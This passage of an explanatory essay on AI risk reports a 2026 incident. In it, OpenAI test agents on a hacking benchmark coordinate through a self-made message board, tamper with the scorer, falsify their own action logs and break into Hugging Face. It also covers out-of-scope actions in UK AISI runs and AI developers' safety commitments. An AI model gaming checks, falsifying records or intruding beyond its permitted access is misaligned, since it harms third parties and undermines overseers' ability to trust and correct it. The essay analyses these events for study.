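Newer models have overtaken all those in the study, and nobody appears to have published a replication using them. The closest results concern accuracy. *HyperLogic* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on a set of difficult logic problems in Chinese. On the hardest third of the problems, Opus 5's correct answers had a median length of 73,400 tokens, compared with 9,500 for its incorrect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's incorrect answers were longer than its correct ones on the easiest problems and shorter on the rest. Neither result shows whether the mistakes were consistent, but long reasoning in a recent model is evidently not a reliable sign of confusion.

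Researchers also disagree about what the length of a model's output measures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models write more on problems that people find hard, even when the models can solve them easily. In the 2025 GPQA tests, people's difficulty ratings predicted length poorly, although different models tended to write the most on the same questions. The finding about long tasks comes from models of mid-2025, and nobody has yet counted repeated mistakes in current models to see whether it still holds.

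The study also tested each model alone, in separate runs. When agents read one another's messages, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they can copy the same mistake, so errors that would have varied across separate runs may instead be similar.

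## Connected agents: what the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows about motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the Hugging Face platform. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The attack comes closer than any experiment in the earlier sections to a complete route from ordinary training to systems that competently work against people.

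*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote.

### From a test to an attack

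The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The instructions said any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

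Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board. One agent found the first way into Hugging Face on 10 July, and hundreds joined the next day. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging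 Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents in its own systems, and the next day the company linked them to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It informed the public on 21 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for example, staff traced suspicious activity to the same test, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

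### What the agents were after

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up this check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round it.

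They tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, to alter the records of their own actions and to tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this seemed to be the main motive, ahead of stealing answers. They had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour:

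| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave several reasons. When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

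OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which the agents cheated by looking for solutions. Fortune (2026) had also reported in late July that they were looking for answers. This motive overlaps with an interest in the scorer, since a record of another run might contain both a solution and a clue about scoring. But the agents already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so interest in the scorer better explains why they kept going.

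The exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what causes an action. The models trained by Mishra and colleagues, for example, worked out the right answer and then chose A. In this case, though, the agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search of the transcripts found no attempts to disguise their reasoning. We can be fairly confident that they were trying to pass a test.

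### How the aim spread between agents

The agent that started the message board was also the first to suggest Hugging Face. On 9 July it noticed a restricted dataset there and considered asking whether anyone had credentials. It then posted about the dataset, and another agent took up the search the next day. On 11 July, after that agent had shown that private files were accessible, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

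The board's founder handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger compute budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

As the aim spread, it moved further from the original task. The agents first aimed to use a flaw in a program, then to get a passing score, then to understand the scorer, and finally to break into a company that might hold a clue about it. Each new aim was a means to the one before it. The credentials they collected would have been useful for almost any purpose, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

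Some agents put the group's project ahead of their own task. An agent that had seen its flag too early called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to disqualify it. Coordinators asked poisoned agents and agents low on budget to try experiments that would probably end their runs. One agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently decided to go ahead because others could benefit.

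OpenAI believes this cooperation began in training, where it had taught models to work together through an official tool. The models then improvised other channels when the tool was unavailable. That resembles goal misgeneralization, since cooperation was useful where OpenAI wanted it and continued where OpenAI did not. But training had also mistakenly rewarded some bad behaviour directly. One agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software received a positive reward after it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it.

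### What connection added

A single agent could not have run some of these experiments, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and so never sees how the scorer works. With a message board, an agent could arrange for information to reach other agents after it had stopped. One agent, with help from about a dozen others, used this method to reveal part of the command that starts the scorer.

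Connection also makes rare behaviour matter more. Suppose that OpenAI launches 20,000 agents and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. Almost every agent would look harmless if tested alone, but the chance that at least one starts a board is

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

After that, the others only have to join. If a safeguard made the behaviour 100 times rarer, the chance would fall to about 2 percent. (These rates are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents.)

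Hägele and colleagues found that a single model's mistakes become less consistent over long tasks. Individual agents using the message board crashed, misread messages and gave up, but others took over their work, so the group pursued the same project for days. The agents also picked up the same mistakes from the board. They spent nearly all their effort trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never set up. Averaging the opinions of a thousand agents would not have corrected that error, because they had all read the same messages.

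The group was not always effective. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Others confidently predicted when their computers would next reset and were wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never achieved their aim of finding a general way past the scorer. The researchers cannot say how much the coordination helped the agents pursue that aim rather than distracting them from it.

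### Whether any agent objected

Many agents recognised in writing that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused to take part for that reason, after judging that another agent was doing something malicious. Another agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using the access it had gained.

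The agents did block one plan. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, using an account the agents had no right to use, and asked the board for consent. Another agent, which had found the first way into Hugging Face, vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

More often, the presence of other agents weakened objections. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered telling a person what was happening, but none tried. They wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. Some treated the board as the proper authority and reported problems there instead.

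### A bad test, disregard for others or a hostile goal

The test's setup explains much of the agents' behavior. The agents were persistent and had impossible tasks, large budgets and a way to reach one another, and some safeguards were off. This supports LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

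But bad configuration does not explain why the agents went ahead with an attack they knew was out of bounds. The transcripts contradict Fortune's July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". In a training task before ExploitGym, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for doing so. It took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded it. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had therefore strengthened this tendency before the agents acted on it in ExploitGym.

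Disregard for other people's interests fits most of the evidence. The agents were trying to get a passing result, and Hugging Face's security was an obstacle to that. A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents frequently looked for ways round automated checks but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, although a few gave malicious files innocent descriptions. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

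The evidence for a lasting wish for control or harm is much weaker. The most worrying sign is that the agents worked on falsifying records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, all of them small tests. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. On 19 July, after the period the investigators studied, agents running on another unreleased model used material the earlier agents had left behind to gain control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

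However, the main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the test. Some agents also gave up their own runs, but this is weak evidence that they weren't bent on survival, because an agent that expects to fail has little to protect, and the group's project continued without it. The published reasoning reads more like an excited engineer's notes than like the villainous text that models produce after narrow fine-tuning.

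The most likely explanation is therefore that the agents pursued a passing score without regard for others, in a badly configured test that encouraged this. That aim was hostile while it lasted, in the sense that pursuing it worked against people. It may not have been stable enough to count as a goal, since different instructions and software sharply reduced the behaviour.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

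The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine test of hacking skill. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the runs took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI made 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions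 to do so.

Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that AISI accepted some of the blame, saying its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. A lack of explicit prohibitions explains less of what OpenAI's agents did, because their instructions ruled out every method except the intended one.

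Even so, 112 of the 122 runs produced no such action, and Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the actions in the other 10. Unless most of the runs used Mythos 5, this suggests that the behavior depended on the model as well as the test. The 90 percent of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face is a share of only those already on the message board, so it isn't comparable with the 8 percent of runs affected here.

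### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish between the three explanations by running the same models again and changing one condition at a time. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Change to the test | Badly configured test | Disregard for others | Lasting hostile goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is solvable | Attacks stop | Attacks become rare, but return when tasks are very hard | Attacks continue |
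| Outside systems are explicitly off limits | Attacks stop | Some continue when they help to pass | Attacks continue, better hidden |
| Agents learn that they have already passed | Attacks stop | Attacks stop | Attacks continue |
| A harmless method works equally well | Agents use it | Agents use it | Some still choose harm |

Telling the agents that they have already passed would be the most informative change. An agent that only wants to pass would then have no further reason to target Hugging Face, while one that wants control would still have a reason. A deceptively aligned agent could still pass this check, so researchers would also need to examine its internal activity and training.

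The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

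## Asteroid defence as an example of preparing for a distant danger

Someone who thinks hostile AI is only a remote possibility can still ask what preparing for it would involve. Asteroid defence is a useful example, because the United States has paid for it since the 1990s even though astronomers know of no sizeable asteroid likely to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. NASA has changed an asteroid's orbit, but it missed the main deadline Congress set for finding sizeable asteroids.

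### Finding the asteroids

In February 2013 an object about 18 metres across, which nobody had seen coming, exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the explosion had the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people.

Larger asteroids hit Earth less often but do far more damage, so Congress told NASA to look for the largest first. In 1998 it gave NASA ten years to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that pass close to Earth's orbit) at least a kilometre across, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. NASA was about two years late, reaching the goal in 2010 according to SciTechDaily. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists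 874 known asteroids of that size and an estimated 50 still to find.

In 2005 Congress lowered the minimum asteroid size for NASA's search to 140 metres and gave the agency until 2020 to find 90 percent of them. NASA had found about 24 percent by September 2014 and 45 percent by April 2025. At that pace, roughly two percentage points a year, it would reach 90 percent in about 2048.

JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) explains that telescopes on the ground struggle to detect asteroids that are as dark as charcoal or hidden in the Sun's glare. JPL, a laboratory that Caltech manages for NASA, is therefore building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect the heat asteroids give off. NASA expects the survey to take 10 to 12 years. The telescope will launch no earlier than September 2027, so NASA will probably reach its 2020 goal in the late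 2030s at the earliest.

Bloomberg Law's *Killer-Asteroid Search Hits Bump as Biden Team Urges NASA Delay* (2022) reported that Congress wanted NASA's asteroid search to go ahead, while the administration said it could wait. NASA had projected that the telescope for the search would need $174.2 million in 2023, but it received $90 million. The telescope's estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its latest planned launch date slipped from 2026 to June 2028. NASA's Office of Inspector General blames unstable funding for much of this, so delaying the spending seems to have raised the cost. In July 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, found the project within its revised budget and schedule but short of reserves.

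NASA still spends modest sums on asteroid defence. Its planetary defence office had a budget of $135.5 million in 2023, about an eighth of what the agency spent on its main programme of planetary missions. In May 2025 the office had one full-time civil servant.

### Scales, thresholds and responsibilities

When a telescope finds an asteroid, astronomers calculate whether it could hit the Earth and grade the danger on two scales. The Torino Scale is for the public. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the asteroid's size, in a way that the paper *2024 YR4* (2026) calls "semi-arbitrary". The Palermo Scale is for specialists and compares one asteroid with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object would cause an impact at least as powerful in the same period:

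score = log₁₀ [chance of impact ÷ (background chance per year × years until the date)]

A score of 0 means the risk from the asteroid equals the background risk, and −2 means it is a hundredth of the background risk.

NASA must alert the White House and Congress when an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gives almost the same threshold for warning the United Nations. This network links observatories and space agencies that track asteroids, while a separate group of space agencies plans how to deflect one. NASA and the US emergency management agency have also held five exercises since 2013 in which officials rehearse their response to an impact. All this means that officials don't have to argue during an alarm about how large a risk is worth reporting or who should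 report it. (AI developers have set thresholds in advance too, mostly for what a model can do.)

### The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds had their first real use in January 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) describes how a telescope in Chile found the asteroid two days after it passed the Earth. Three centres, one in California and two in Italy, soon calculated that it might hit on 22 December 2032.

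| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Automated systems flagged the asteroid |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | The chance had passed the warning threshold |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | The chance reached its peak |
| 23 February 2025 | 0.004% | The alarm was over |

The first estimate put asteroid 2024 YR4 slightly above −2 on the Palermo Scale. The estimated risk peaked at 62 times that level, which added about 1.8 to the score but still left it below the background risk. The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino Scale. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls it the most significant impact threat in almost two decades.

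The estimated chance of an impact rose for weeks although the asteroid's path had not changed. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, and the Earth occupies one of them. The chance of an impact is then 1 percent. If new observations rule out two-thirds of the line but not the part where the Earth is, the chance rises to 3 percent. The next observations will most likely rule out that part too, and the chance will fall to almost nothing.

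Astronomers could also forecast how their estimate of the impact risk would change. In early February the International Asteroid Warning Network (2025) expected it to fall below 0.1 percent, but said it could exceed 20 percent in the worst case. At least 63 observatories and instruments made over 500 observations. During the same weeks, wildfires destroyed the homes of 150 JPL staff and forced the laboratory to shut down a server. Fortunately, two other centres were doing the same calculations.

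NASA (2026) still put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Moon at 4.3 percent until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled it out. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives the asteroid's diameter as about 61 metres and reports that it cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years.

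The tracking and warnings worked well, but if the threat had been real, there would have been less than eight years to act. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, the asteroid scientist Patrick Michel called a mission to deflect or destroy the asteroid "not infeasible" but said it would have allowed no error. Astronomers have had even less warning of other asteroids. In July 2019 they discovered one at least 60 metres across on the day it passed closer to Earth than the Moon.

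### The DART test

NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids before anyone needed one. It launched the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) in November 2021, and the mission cost about $325 million in total. On 26 September 2022 the spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a moonlet about 160 metres across orbiting a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA chose a moonlet because ground-based telescopes can time its orbit from the regular dips in brightness as the two bodies pass in front of each other.

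Before the collision, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. In October 2022 NASA announced that the collision had shortened this by 32 minutes, to 11 hours and 23 minutes, and later measurements showed a reduction of about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

The result was so large because the impact threw debris off the surface, which pushed the moonlet much as exhaust pushes a rocket. The best estimate is that the debris multiplied the spacecraft's own push by about 3.6. Physicists had expected an effect like this but could not reliably predict its size, because it depends on what the asteroid is made of and how loosely it holds together. A different asteroid might therefore respond differently.

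A successful test also does not mean that a spacecraft is ready to launch. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity still had no way to deflect the many asteroids that astronomers have yet to find.

Even with a spacecraft ready, deflecting an asteroid would depend on acting early. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 300 kilometres in a year and about 3,000 in ten years, and usually further because the push also changes the length of each orbit. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a push that would prevent an impact if made ten years ahead could fail if made one year ahead.

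### What waiting for a warning costs

The same reasoning applies to any safeguard that takes years to build. Suppose a defence takes 10 years to develop and put in place, and the warning has a 30% chance of coming 5 years ahead, a 30% chance of coming 10 years ahead and a 40% chance of coming 20 years ahead. One group starts work when the warning comes, while another has already done enough to leave only five years of work.

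| Warning time | Chance | Start at the warning | Five years of work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | Too late | Just in time |
| 10 years | 30% | Just in time | 5 years to spare |
| 20 years | 40% | 10 years to spare | 15 years to spare |

Waiting fails in 30% of cases, and starting early prevents all of those failures. But if the project ran two years late, as NEO Surveyor did, waiting would fail in 60% of cases and starting early would fail in 30%.

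Early work also costs money, and it may prove useless because the danger never comes or because the work prepared for the wrong thing. Suppose it costs 5 units, and being caught without a defence costs 1,000. Early work is then worth paying for if

chance that the danger is real × 0.30 × chance that the work proves useful × 1,000 > 5

| Chance that the danger is real | Chance that the work proves useful | Expected loss avoided | Worth 5 units? |
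|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 30 | Yes |
| 10% | 20% | 6 | Yes, barely |
| 10% | 10% | 3 | No |
| 1% | 100% | 3 | No |

The work in the second row is worth doing although it has an 80% chance of being useless even if the danger is real. But the argument doesn't justify unlimited spending on every conceivable danger. If the danger has only a 1% chance of being real, spending 5 units is too much, although a project costing 1 unit would still be worthwhile.

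### Russell's asteroid and the limits of the comparison

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell compared AI risk to a hypothetical large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, he wrote, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. He was replying to people who thought AI risk too remote to work on, such as Andrew Ng, who had compared it with overpopulation on Mars.

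The comparison assumes that AI is on course for disaster, as Russell's asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, but nobody has shown this. Astronomers can also calculate an orbit from a few laws of motion, and each new observation narrows the range of possible paths. Nobody can predict the course of AI this way. Even researchers' estimates of when machines will be able to do all human work shift by decades with the wording of the question. Officials have no way to measure when the chance of a hostile system has passed 1 percent.

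Testing trained models for hidden goals is more like the asteroid search that Congress ordered in 1998 than like responding to an asteroid already on its way. NASA began the search to find out whether any large asteroid was a threat, and most of what it found was reassuring. But astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have yet to find, while safety researchers have no such estimate for hidden goals.

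Russell's argument about lead time requires only a reasonable chance that a clear warning would come too late, so being unable to calculate AI's course doesn't refute it. If anything, people who can't forecast a danger have less reason to count on a long warning.

Early work on AI safety is more likely to prove useless than early work on asteroid defence. The engineers who built DART knew that any asteroid they might have to deflect would obey the same laws of motion as Dimorphos, but a safeguard that works on today's language models may not work on whatever replaces them. Ng's original position implies that the chance of useful early work is close to zero, so even a small effort would be wasted. That was easier to believe in 2015 than it is now that companies sell agents whose behaviour researchers can test directly.

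Because people build AI themselves, they can also hold back a system until they know how to control it, an option they don't have with asteroids.

### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists held back some of their own experiments in the 1970s. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. Nobody could measure the risk. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment himself, asked scientists everywhere to stop certain work voluntarily. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume it.

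They matched the precautions for each experiment to how dangerous they guessed it to be. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while the riskiest permitted work needed sealed rooms with airlocks. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, but somebody had to develop these first. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as those with highly dangerous microbes.

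The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these recommendations in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harm did not appear. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the technique had caused no documented hazard to public health. This doesn't show that the precautions prevented a disaster, since the original fear may have been mistaken. If it was, the precautions led only to some delay and some expensive laboratories.

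Asilomar shows that researchers can agree on precautions without first agreeing on a probability, though the biologists there did need to know how the harm might happen. They could not say how likely a bacterium was to escape and spread, but they knew that one unable to survive outside the laboratory would be much safer. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a secure sandbox, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from their sandbox.

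The biologists also had an easier task politically. Most of them worked at universities and depended on public grants, so the agencies that funded the research could enforce the rules. The biologists kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier but meant that the rules did not address deliberate misuse. A similar agreement on AI would have to bind companies that compete with one another and have many millions of customers.

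## What AI developers have promised to do when warning signs appear

The biologists at Asilomar knew how to make their experiments safer. In 2015, Andrew Ng objected that AI researchers had no similar starting point, so he saw no productive way to work on the problem of hostile AI. Some researchers worked on it anyway, and one of their methods now helps train nearly every chatbot. AI companies later promised to take specific precautions if their models showed signs of danger. They have since weakened several of those promises, although in 2026 they delayed or shelved models even when no published rule clearly required it.

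### What became of early safety research

A year after Ng's remark, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They chose five problems they considered "ready for experimentation today". The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has one objective in mind but the system does something harmful instead.

| Problem | Question for researchers | Position in 2026 |
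|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | How can people supervise a system when they can check only a little of its work? | In wide use, with people and other models scoring samples |
| Reward hacking | How can designers stop a system from earning its reward in unintended ways? | Developers test for it, but it still happens |
| Safe exploration | How can a system try things out in training without doing damage? | Developers rely mostly on sandboxes, some of which have leaked |
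| Distributional change | How can a system behave well in unfamiliar situations? | More varied training helps, but not reliably |
| Negative side effects | How can a system do its task without damaging other things? | Special penalties have apparently seen little use outside research |

Work on side effects has had the least practical influence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, and describes a test in which an agent must cross a small simulated world without changing it irreversibly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and discusses what such frameworks do not adequately address.

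Oversight went much better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained systems without writing down a reward at all. A person watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the system then trained to earn high scores. If the two clips score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

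*e*ᵃ ÷ (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73 percent. The method worked for Atari games and simulated robots, although people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours.

OpenAI later used this method to turn language models into assistants, including ChatGPT, and other developers adopted versions of it. So researchers had productive work to do within two years of Ng's remark. But the method rewards what looks good to the person judging, which is not always what that person wants. In one early test, a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, by moving between the object and the camera. Human feedback also made chatbots good enough to sell, which probably sped up the industry whose risks the researchers were trying to reduce.

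### How if-then commitments work

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated warning sign appears. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who shares Ng's view should expect the sign never to appear, in which case the promise requires little more than testing for it.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework a few months later. The table shows how each works now, using one of Anthropic's thresholds as an example.

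| | Anthropic: AI that speeds up AI research | OpenAI: dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI makes progress twice as fast | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or improving AI |
| Test | Trends in models' abilities, and forecasts | Tests of each model's abilities |
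| Promised step | Log all critical development work, strengthen security, examine models for bad tendencies and publish a report that outsiders review | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Who decides | Senior executives, the board and a trust | Leadership, advised by a safety group, with a board committee that can delay releases |

Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

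Both companies can change their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That looks unwise now that researchers have seen fine-tuning on a narrow task make models misbehave on unrelated subjects.

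The people who decide whether to hold back a model have interests besides safety. Anthropic's trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita warned that founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so a long delay could now cost them a lot of money.

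### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping its pledge. The first was that the warning signs had turned out to be hard to read. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that tests of whether models could help make biological weapons could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. The second, which is a serious argument, was that if Anthropic paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the policy states that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means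 Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had become a problem in practice.

Critics felt misled. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He is right that it binds the company very little, but it does make the company's progress easier to check, because Anthropic now publishes goals and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one target, on finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early.

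The threshold for faster AI research became relevant in November. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks.

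According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense when benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. A week earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed a previous acceleration only after it happened. But Anthropic has kept some of the forecasts confidential, so outsiders cannot properly check its judgment.

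The steps listed for this threshold concern security, record-keeping and testing rather than delay. Even so, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next flagship model for six weeks, until January 2027. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough, and that no incident had prompted it. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* (2026) adds that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it in research on more powerful ones. (Reports differ on one point, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in releases rather than in training.)

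Six weeks is a small part of a year. If the company really is moving at twice its former pace, stopping all its work on more capable models for that long would bring the yearly average down to about

2 × (46 ÷ 52) ≈ 1.8 times the former pace

and Anthropic has stopped much less than that. The delay is more useful as time to finish particular repairs. Amodei himself still thinks that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

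### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

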